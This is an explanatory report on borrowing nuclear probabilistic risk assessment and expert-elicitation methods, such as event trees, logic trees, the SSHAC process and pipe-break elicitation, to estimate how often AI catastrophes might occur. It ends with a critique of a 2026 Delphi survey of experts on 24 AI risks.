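# Adapting nuclear expert elicitation to estimate how often AI catastrophes might occur

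## What does it mean to give a frequency to an AI catastrophe that has never happened?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation will have a serious accident. Analysts split the accident into steps, give each step a frequency or a probability, and combine the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC guide by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), reports that many countries now require one for every operating plant. Most of the accidents in these assessments have never happened. Where there are too few records, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and measuring how unsure they are.

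Since 2024, several research groups have tried the same approach on artificial intelligence. They work on one catastrophe mode at a time, meaning one class of causal pathway by which AI could cause catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack that terrorists prepare with help from AI. Nobody can get a figure like "0.01 a year" for such an attack by counting past cases, so it matters what the figure means and where it comes from.

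### Risk as a list of scenarios

Nuclear and AI analysts mostly share one definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One set of answers makes a triplet of scenario (s), likelihood (p) and consequence (x). The risk is the full set of triplets:

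R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

One triplet for a factory might read: fire, 0.01%, $100,000 of damage and two injuries.

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of possible scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. They draw this list as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent small loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, yet few governments would treat them alike.

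Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other" for everything nobody has thought of, and assigning it a probability too. Analysts always have at least some evidence about this category, because they know that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is stronger when the record is longer, but it is weak for AI because the record is short and the category is probably large. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but cannot yet do so for general-purpose AI systems.

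### From an initiating event to an accident

An initiating event starts an accident sequence, and analysts express its frequency as a number of events per year. For example, Siu and colleagues use an illustrative frequency of 0.05 a year for a nuclear plant losing its connection to the electricity grid. The plant then depends on emergency diesel generators to keep its cooling systems running.

An event tree starts from the initiating event and works forwards, with a branch wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. For example, the generators may or may not start, and if they don't, the operators may or may not restore power before the fuel overheats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generators fail with probability 0.002 and that the operators then fail with probability 0.1. If the initiating event has a frequency of 0.05 a year, the path through both failures has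 a frequency of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year. The 0.1 is a conditional probability, the chance that the operators fail when the generators have already failed, which may be higher than on an ordinary day.

The 0.002 could come from a fault tree, which works backwards from one failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start 3% of the time. If these failures are independent, both generators fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But both draw fuel from the same tank, and contaminated fuel stops both with probability 0.001. The total is about 0.002, and more than half of it comes from the shared cause. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* notes that analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once. Finally, the analysts add up the frequencies of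 all the sequences that end in the same outcome. A full plant model can contain thousands or even millions of sequences.

AI researchers have borrowed this structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the size of the harm. It carries a range of values through the calculation and reports a distribution of outcomes, which still shows rare disasters that the single product Kaplan and Garrick warned against would hide.

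### Frequency and degree of belief

Statisticians have argued for two centuries about what a probability is. Kaplan and Garrick think both camps are right about different things, and they use a separate word for each idea. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, which someone could in principle measure, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment. A probability is a degree of belief. They define its scale by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, which gives a probability a clear meaning even for an event that happens only once. If you are exactly as confident that your horse will win tomorrow's race as that you will draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower, your probability is 0.632.

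Probability and frequency can be combined. A person can give a single probability that the next toss of a coin will come up heads. But they should give a spread of values for the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, because the coin may be bent. Kaplan and Garrick call this a "probability of frequency".

A frequency estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory variability is the randomness that a model treats as irreducible, such as how many times a pump will fail in its next hundred starts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the pump's underlying failure rate, and evidence could reduce it. Siu and colleagues stress that analysts choose which uncertainties to treat as aleatory and which as epistemic when they build the model.

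Epistemic uncertainty can be wide enough that the "best estimate" depends heavily on whether it means the median or the mean. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose frequency of core damage lies, with 90% confidence, between one in a million and one in 10,000 a year. On the skewed distribution they assume, the median is one in 100,000 a year and the mean is 2.7 times the median.

For an event that may happen only once, "0.01 a year" can have three meanings. It can describe a thought experiment in which many worlds start the year in the same condition and one in a hundred suffers the catastrophe before the year ends. It can express a degree of belief about the one actual world, as strong as the belief that a blind draw from a hundred coupons will produce the single marked one. Or it can be the average of someone's beliefs about several possible frequencies. Kaplan (1997) sets out all three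 in *The Words of Risk Analysis* and finds the last the most useful, because it shows how unsure the estimator is. None of the three implies that a catastrophe is "due" in a hundred years' time.

### A worked example

Suppose that capable groups make 2 attempts a year at a mass-casualty biological attack with AI help. One attempt in ten produces a working weapon, and one working weapon in twenty causes a catastrophe. The numbers are again invented:

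2 attempts a year × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 catastrophes a year

Analysts convert this frequency (λ) into the probability of at least one catastrophe within t years using the formula 1 − e^(−λt). At a frequency of 0.01 per year, the probability over five years is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%. This is slightly less than the 5% given by multiplying 0.01 by five, because multiplication counts a five-year period with two catastrophes twice. The formula also works for an event that can happen only once, because it describes only the wait for the first one.

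Giving a frequency to such an event requires assuming a constant rate. Siu and colleagues say this means that the process producing the events must not change over time, and that one event must not make another more or less likely. They concede that the first condition fails over many years even for nuclear plants, because owners modify them. For AI it could fail much sooner. If attempts doubled every year, from 2 in the first year to 32 in the fifth, the same calculation would give about 27%. The second condition looks doubtful too, since a failed attack can teach the next group something and a successful one can lead to a police crackdown.

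Publishing only the average rate of 0.01 a year can also hide disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert is certain of that rate, while another gives a 90% chance that this kind of attack cannot work and a 10% chance that it succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year. Both average 0.01, but over fifty years the first expert's view implies a 39% chance of catastrophe and the second's implies 10%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the second expert should lower their average to about 0.004, while the first has no reason to change theirs.

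### How experts supply the inputs

In an elicitation, a facilitator defines each quantity exactly and asks every expert for a range as well as a best guess. Nuclear analysts use a demanding version called the SSHAC process, which has four levels of rigour, for earthquakes and similar hazards. In a Delphi study, the experts answer in rounds, and between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate).

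A good estimator is well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance occur. Siu and colleagues report that early nuclear assessments took their initiating-event frequencies from expert judgment, and that later statistics produced lower figures, so the experts had erred on the cautious side. But we can't check estimates for AI catastrophes this way, because initiating events occur often enough to leave a record and no AI catastrophe has happened.

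Monte Carlo simulation applies the arithmetic to the experts' ranges. In the example above, a computer would draw one value for the number of attempts and one for each of the two probabilities, multiply the three values, and store the result. It would repeat this many thousands of times. The stored results form a distribution in place of the single 0.01.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows. Each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. For example, an arrow might run from "the group has AI help" to "the group obtains a working weapon", with one probability for groups that have help and another for groups that do not. The advantages, according to Jackson and colleagues, are that the network shows which steps depend on which and that analysts can update it when a test result or an incident comes in. The disadvantage is that experts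 must estimate many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with five other yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 32, and experts find it hard to estimate even a few well.

AI studies add two terms. A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity, such as a benchmark score, that analysts use to infer a factor in the risk model. Uplift is how much such a factor increases when attackers have AI, compared with when they don't.

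### Why safety cases need such estimates

AI developers have so far put more work into safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given context. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases are not meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is.

That gap is easy to miss because a developer can measure so much else. A company might argue that its model refuses to help with dangerous pathogens, that outsiders need weeks to get past the refusals, and that staff close an offending account within hours. The company can check all of this with tests and usage logs. But whether the safeguards are sufficient still depends on how often a capable group attempts a mass-casualty attack. They may be ample if there is one attempt a century, but at ten attempts a year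 the risk is a thousand times higher with the same safeguards.

The company can't determine that number from any metric it collects in operation, because a capable group may use a competitor's model, disguise its purpose, or give up before anyone notices. Even a perfect detector would record almost no attempts. Suppose it records none in five years. The chance of that is 5% if the true rate is 0.6 attempts a year, 61% if it is 0.1, and 95% if it is 0.01. Five years without an attempt is therefore evidence against rates above roughly 0.6 a year, but it barely helps distinguish between lower rates, even those that differ by a factor of ten or more. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, that the lack of recent attacks only sets an upper bound on the risk.

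Nuclear regulators get some evidence from precursors, which are observed events that complete part of an accident sequence without the final harm. Foiled plots could serve as precursors for AI catastrophes, though only some plots become known. Someone still has to judge how well a few old cases predict next year's frequency, and a developer who declines to give an estimate is in effect assuming that the frequency is low.

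Kaplan and Garrick hold that when data are insufficient, probability is the only tool left, and that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. The first claim is persuasive for AI catastrophes, but the second is too strong in practice. When the evidence is five years without a catastrophe, each expert's estimate depends mostly on what they believed beforehand, so well-informed experts can differ by orders of magnitude.

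Analysts estimating the frequency of AI catastrophes also face three difficulties that reactor analysts mostly avoid. First, an attacker, unlike a failing pump, looks for the weakest safeguard and changes plan when a defence appears. Nuclear security rules specify the attacker that a site must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat, but assign no frequency to it. Second, the hazard changes quickly. Developers release more capable AI models within months, while a reactor keeps most of its design for decades. Third, a reactor holds a finite stock of radioactive material, which limits the damage an accident can do. This limit appears on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves as the "maximum possible damage". An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems has no comparable physical limit short of the whole human population.

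## How do nuclear analysts estimate events that nobody has seen?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, estimated the likelihood and consequences of accidents that no commercial reactor had suffered. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that modelled two American plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and applied the results to a fleet of 100. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It then used weather and population data to estimate how many people the radioactive release would kill. The executive summary compared the risk with other hazards, and estimated that an accident at any of the 100 plants had roughly a one in a million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more, about the same as a meteorite.

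The team had failure records for valves and pumps but much less data on large pipes or on operators under stress, and it filled the gaps with judgement. It still claimed its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five either way.

A 1978 review undermined that claim. The review group, which the NRC had set up under the physicist Harold Lewis, endorsed event trees and fault trees and urged the NRC to use them more widely. But it could not tell whether the probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, and it called the stated error bounds "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, weak statistics and an inconsistent way of carrying uncertainty through the calculation. The NRC kept the methods, but in January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

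Ten weeks later, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck, letting coolant escape for more than two hours, and operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Safety rules at the time concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and routine disturbances, followed by further failures, contributed more to the risk of a melted core than such a rupture did, and the accident supported that finding.

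The accident gave much less support to the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had by then run for very roughly 500 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of a core melt by that date. A rate five times higher implies about 12%. One accident, at a plant of a different design from the two in the study, can't show which rate is closer to the truth. A PRA can therefore be right about which accident sequences matter most while its estimate of their total frequency remains in doubt.

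### Why two studies of the same sites disagreed

In the mid-1980s two groups used expert judgement to estimate how often earthquakes would shake nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains harder than a given level. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the one at Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, did the other. The two groups ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

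According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, Livermore researchers investigating the gap first found three technical causes. The two groups had used different cut-offs for the smallest earthquake to count and different models of how shaking travels, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. This explained the different answers, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the inputs to how each group had questioned its experts. Once the researchers allowed for that, the mean estimates differed only by small factors.

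Averaging had made the disagreement look worse, because one high estimate can dominate a mean. If four experts put a frequency at one in 100,000 a year and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000, the mean is about one in 4,800. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments for critical infrastructure* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) cites a 1992 analysis by the engineer Allin Cornell, who found that the two studies had broadly similar medians and attributed Livermore's higher means to its wider spread. The wider spread can't fully explain the difference, because the National Research Council shows Livermore's median well above EPRI's at two of three sample sites.

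The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to reconcile the two studies. After Livermore found why the studies differed, the sponsors instead asked the committee for a procedure defined clearly enough that different organisations could apply it independently and get comparable results. The committee published it in 1997.

### Who does what in a SSHAC study

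The central idea is to separate the people who argue for a theory from the people who decide how much weight it gets. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) define four main roles:

- Technical integrators form the team that judges the evidence and builds the model. They take responsibility for the result.
- Resource experts present a set of data impartially, including its limits, and don't interpret it.
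- Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it when the team challenges them.
- The participatory peer review panel consists of independent specialists who follow the project from the first plan to the final report.

One person can switch roles if everyone present knows it. An integrator may spend an hour as the proponent of her own model and then go back to judging it with the others. The NRC reports that people who did this revealed weaknesses in their own models, and that some proposed leaving their models out.

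All four levels of study have the same goal and require defined roles, evaluation, integration, documentation and peer review. They differ in how many people take part and how much those people interact.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team, about two people | Little or none; the team reviews the literature | About two |
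| 2 | One or more small teams | The team contacts them individually | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, each producing one joint model | Workshops | About four to seven |
| 4 | Several experts or small expert teams, each producing its own model | Workshops | About four to seven |

At Level 4, a technical facilitator integrator interviews each expert or team separately and then combines their models. The default is equal weight, but the facilitator has to justify whatever weights he uses. Some other elicitation methods weight experts by their performance on test questions. The NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as equally reassuring, and sponsors have come to favour Level 3 because it is less burdensome. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC asked every operating plant in the United States to re-examine its earthquake hazard, and all of them can now draw on a Level 3 study.

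### From evaluation to integration

A Level 3 study starts with a project plan, which the review panel checks. The integrators then begin the evaluation phase by compiling every dataset, model and method that might be relevant to the site. At the first workshop, resource experts present the data, and the team works out which open questions affect the answer most. At the second, proponents of rival models debate the models' merits, and the team cross-examines the proponents.

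In the integration phase, the team holds a series of working meetings to turn this material into a model with weights. A hazard analyst runs a preliminary version and shows which parts contribute most to the uncertainty. At the third workshop, the review panel questions the team about its choices. The team then revises the model and briefs the panel on the final version before running the final calculation.

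The usual form of the model is a logic tree. It looks like an event tree, but its branches are rival assumptions about how the world works, and the weights on them are degrees of belief. Take an invented case with two uncertainties. The team gives 60% weight to shaking model A and 40% to model B. It gives 70% to a largest possible earthquake of magnitude 6.5 and 30% to one of 7.2. Each path through the tree yields a yearly frequency of damaging shaking:

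| Shaking model | Largest magnitude | Weight | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 0.42 | 0.00002 |
| A | 7.2 | 0.18 | 0.00006 |
| B | 6.5 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
| B | 7.2 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

The weighted mean is about 0.00008 a year and the median is 0.00006. The last path has only 12% of the weight but contributes 43% of the mean. A real tree has far more branches, and a sensitivity analysis finds the few that, like this one, strongly affect the result.

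The weights should capture what the guidelines call the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. To look inclusive, a team may give a token weight to a theory it considers indefensible. The NRC forbids this, partly because including such a theory can distort the result in unforeseen ways. A team may also make the opposite mistake and set the range too narrow, because people underestimate what they don't know and the published models may not cover every possibility.

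No calculation can show that a team has met its target, so confidence in the result has to come from the procedure and the panel that observed it. The NRC acknowledges that no such test exists, and adds that if one did, nobody would need a SSHAC study.

### Guarding against bias

The guidelines list several habits that distort expert judgement. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. Experts who anchor stay too close to a number they saw early on. Others give too much weight to a recent or dramatic event, judge a scenario more likely because it makes a good story, or rely on conditions they never state. The NRC says studies have found that warning people about these habits is the most effective remedy, but it doesn't name the studies.

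The practical precautions look more convincing. Before the first workshop, the analyst can divide all shaking levels by a reference value, so that the experts see which assumptions matter without seeing whether the site looks dangerous. The team doesn't write up its preliminary model in detail, because people who have put weeks into a text are reluctant to change it. Facilitators ask for the technical reason behind each preference and probe the ends of each range. If the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design, the experts may drift towards a result that the design can withstand, so the guidelines advise withholding the numerical results from them until late in the project.

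The review panel checks that the team has considered all the relevant evidence, justified every weight and exclusion, and followed the procedure, not whether the panel agrees with the model. It reviews the work throughout the study, because a flaw found only at the end can mean repeating most of it. When the study ends, the panel writes a closure letter. The report must be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. The regulator may still reject the study, although the NRC considers that unlikely if the study was properly conducted.

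A finished study also eventually becomes outdated. When new data or models appear, the guidelines recommend doing a quick Level 1 study with them and comparing the result with the old one. The owner can then keep the old study, revise one part of it, or replace it.

### Pipe breaks as ratios

The NRC used a different design to estimate how often reactor cooling pipes break. Plants have had small leaks, but no main coolant pipe has suddenly ruptured. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) describe the exercise in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829).

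Four of the panel's 12 members first estimated break frequencies for five base cases, each a particular pipe system under defined conditions. Two relied on operating records and two on computer models of how cracks grow. The panel members then answered questions about other pipes, break sizes and plant ages, mainly as ratios to these base cases. An expert might judge that a certain pipe breaks four times as often as the one in the base case, and almost certainly between one and 30 times as often. If the base case has a frequency of one in 10 million a year, that answer becomes four in 10 million, with a range from one in 10 million to three in a million. An engineer who has spent a career comparing pipes can judge such a ratio much more easily than an absolute frequency like 0.0000004 a year.

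The experts were also asked to assume that owners would keep running and inspecting the plants much as before, and to leave out rare loads such as large earthquakes.

Each expert gave a low, a middle and a high value. The analysts expected overconfidence, so they widened the ranges of experts who claimed less uncertainty than was typical of the group. They then combined the 12 sets of answers with a geometric mean, which keeps one extreme answer from dominating.

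For pressurised water reactors, the most common type, the estimated median frequency of a break about seven inches across or larger was roughly three in 10 million a year. The mean was about five times higher, and the 90% range ran from about one in 70 million to six in a million, a factor of more than 400. For breaks of half an inch or more, where the experts had data from real leaks, the range spanned a factor of about 33. Other ways of combining the experts' answers gave markedly different results, so the report does not recommend one set of figures for every use.

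The pipe study and SSHAC differ in how much they assume experts already know. The pipe panel met for training and discussion, but each member answered individually and a formula combined the answers. In a SSHAC Level 3 study, the members debate until they can all endorse one model. According to the NRC, classical elicitation assumes that experts arrive with the answers, whereas the SSHAC process assumes that they will learn during the project. A drawback of learning together is that team members may come to share a mistake.

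### Do the studies agree with one another?

The committee wanted results to be reproducible. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas provide the best recent evidence on reproducibility. They collected thirty site studies, all but one for nuclear facilities. Fourteen had followed SSHAC: one at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4. For each study, they measured how much the estimates of shaking varied at a given yearly frequency. Their preferred measure, σ_haz, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the shaking.

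Most studies had a σ_haz between 0.3 and 0.6, which means the 84th percentile of the shaking is between 1.8 and 3.3 times the 16th. The spread in frequency is wider because frequency falls steeply as shaking rises. On a typical slope, a threefold range in shaking corresponds to about a ninefold range in frequency.

A study's SSHAC level had little effect on how much uncertainty it reported. Level 3 studies reported slightly more uncertainty on average than studies outside SSHAC, and the amount varied less among them, but two outliers outside SSHAC account for much of that contrast. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that strict regulators, and SSHAC's own influence on other analysts, have brought the two groups closer together. They also suggest that the Level 3 studies may cluster for some types of shaking because they use similar models, which would explain part of their consistency.

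Cases at single sites favour SSHAC more. At the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, a preliminary study in 1996 had a σ_haz of about 0.2 for slow shaking, and the later Level 4 study raised it to about 0.5. The first team had probably been overconfident. At the Koeberg plant in South Africa, a Level 2 study narrowed an unusually wide spread to the normal range. But both are before-and-after comparisons, and the later teams also had more data.

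The highest outlier in the collection is Livermore's 1994 estimate for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with a σ_haz about twice the average. The NRC published it as a revised estimate, after the laboratory had found the fault in its questioning. So two groups can come to agree fairly well on the mean and still differ widely on how much uncertainty to assign.

None of these comparisons is as strict a test of reproducibility as giving the same site, at the same time, to two teams that don't communicate.

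### Are the studies accurate?

The NRC named both consistency and accuracy among its aims in its *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). The evidence for accuracy is far weaker than the evidence for consistency. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas measured how wide the studies' ranges were but not whether they were accurate, and they say there is no correct level of uncertainty for a study to match.

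The PEGASOS study in Switzerland shows how hard it is to settle a dispute about accuracy. The operators of the four Swiss nuclear plants paid for it at the regulator's request, and it followed SSHAC at Level 4. Its results, published in 2004, put the earthquake hazard well above earlier estimates. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method for assessing earthquake hazards at Swiss nuclear power plants* (2005) that the results did not fit the region's earthquake history, and that the process had pooled opinions where it should have tested models against data. Robert Budnitz, who had chaired SSHAC, and colleagues defended the method, and seismologists who had worked on PEGASOS rejected Klügel's comparison with the historical record.

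Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Klügel's employer faced the cost of a higher estimate and his critics had designed the method or carried out the study. But his demand that analysts check models against observations was reasonable, and under SSHAC's current guidelines, integrators should do so where they can. The operators followed up with a refinement project, which finished in 2013. A later comparison for Beznau, one of the Swiss sites, found about as much uncertainty in two national studies and a regional one as in the two Level 4 studies, though this doesn't show who was right about the hazard itself.

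Observations can test such figures only slowly, even across many sites. Suppose thirty sites each have a one in 10,000 chance a year of shaking beyond some level, and their instruments run for fifty years. If the sites are independent, the chance of seeing no such event at any of them is 86%. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance of seeing none is still 22%.

The National Research Council reviewed SSHAC's original guidelines and was impressed by the facilitated workshops. It thought the most important lesson was that careful choice of experts and skilful discussion improve a study. But it was not sure that experts can judge what their whole field believes, as the original guidelines required. (Under the later target, technically defensible interpretations, experts instead judge what the evidence supports.) It also thought that the statistics were at times more sophisticated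 than the data justified, and that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. It complained that SSHAC had not documented how it drew its lessons from earlier studies. SSHAC claimed to have reviewed a number of them but cited only Livermore's and EPRI's.

A well-run process can therefore remove disagreement caused by careless questioning and leave a record that others can challenge, but neither result shows that the final frequency is close to the truth. An AI developer or regulator who borrows the process should expect the same benefits and limitation.

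### Practices that could transfer to AI

1. Split each catastrophe into steps, and ask experts about the steps.
2. Define every quantity exactly, along with the conditions that the experts should assume.
3. Separate the people who present data, the people who argue for a theory and the people who set the weights.
4. Review all the relevant data and models before anyone sets a weight.
5. Make proponents defend their models in front of the people who will judge them.
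6. Put rival theories on a logic tree with explicit weights, and leave out those that nobody can defend.
7. Work out a few base cases in detail, and ask for other values as ratios to them.
8. Ask for ranges as well as best guesses, and widen the ranges of experts who claim unusually little uncertainty.
9. Keep early results from becoming anchors, especially when a sponsor would prefer a particular answer.
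10. Appoint an independent panel that follows the work from the start and reports on it at the end.
11. Publish the mean, the median and the spread, show how they change with the method of combining experts, and give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation.
12. Match the effort to the stakes, and re-examine the estimate whenever important new evidence appears.

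## What do experts say when asked about catastrophe directly?

In the nuclear studies, experts answer questions about parts of an accident, and analysts calculate the total. A quicker way is to describe the whole catastrophe, ask experts how likely it is, and average their answers. Several groups have used this direct method for AI, since one questionnaire can cover dozens of risks.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

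In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, invited people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let experts volunteer through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by nomination, 20% completed the survey. About 45% of the panel worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

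The study ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. Each expert judged only the risks they claimed to know, so the number of judges ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Between rounds, experts communicated anonymously and in writing, so nobody had to defend an estimate under questioning, as proponents must in a SSHAC workshop. The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saves time but makes it easy to leave them unchanged.

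Experts rated each risk by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept its description of the second scenario short, and concedes that experts may have imagined different policies.

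Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
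| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the panel at random from its own members many times and recalculating the mean each time. The intervals show how much the mean might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how unsure each expert is. They can also be used to estimate roughly how much the experts disagreed. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities answered, their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Many must have answered well below the mean, and some far above it.

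Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also expect some upward bias, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and because each expert rated only their own specialities. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff were on the panel of 272, too few to have moved the results much.

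The team is less cautious when it compares the figures with safety limits. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The team's online summary, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, changes "many" to "most established". The paper cites two American dam-safety guidelines as support. Dam engineers estimate how likely one dam is to fail and how many people the flood would kill, so it isn't obvious that their limits fit a panel's average belief about ten different kinds of harm.

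### What counted as catastrophic

The severity scale has a separate threshold for each of those ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harms include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. The team admits that these may not be equally bad. For example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report that models the risk of epidemics, treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, the financial threshold is about eighty times lower than the threshold for deaths.

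The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in harm a year. A risk can reach even the higher threshold without any single disaster, because the question concerned total harm over five years. One panellist, writing about discrimination by AI systems, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep its cost below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Ordinary crime causes losses on a similar scale. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and five years of such losses would exceed the threshold.

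The 18 risks mix sudden disasters, which a PRA could model, with gradual damage, which it would have to treat differently. A PRA can't give a frequency for a loss that builds up steadily, because such a loss has no initiating event. The published means don't show how much of each the experts had in mind.

### Do the 24 answers fit together?

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) repeated the finding about 18 of 24 risks. Whether experts expect some kind of catastrophe by 2030 depends on how the risks relate to one another, though a reader could easily conclude from the finding that they do.

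Suppose that 18 of the risks have a 10% chance of catastrophe each and the other six have 5%, which are the lowest values that fit the results. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

or about 89%. Using the actual means for the five risks in the table raises it to 93%. But suppose instead that the risks overlap completely, so that every catastrophe of any kind is also a case of dangerous capabilities. Then the chance is no more than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated. So the study leaves open whether its panel thinks a catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely or close to certain.

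Correlation between the risks can't fully explain the estimates, because it doesn't affect the expected number of risks that lead to catastrophe. That number is the sum of the risks' probabilities, which is at least 18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. If each catastrophe belonged to only one risk, the panel would on average be expecting at least two separate catastrophes in five years. It seems more likely that experts counted the same disaster under several risks.

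Experts could count the same catastrophe under more than one risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", although they explain in their supplement that they chose this list of risks partly because its categories were meant to be mutually exclusive. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had the same problem when it estimated the chances of various mass-death events. One of its forecasters noted an overlap with the row for AI, and wasn't sure whether that row included wars caused by AI.

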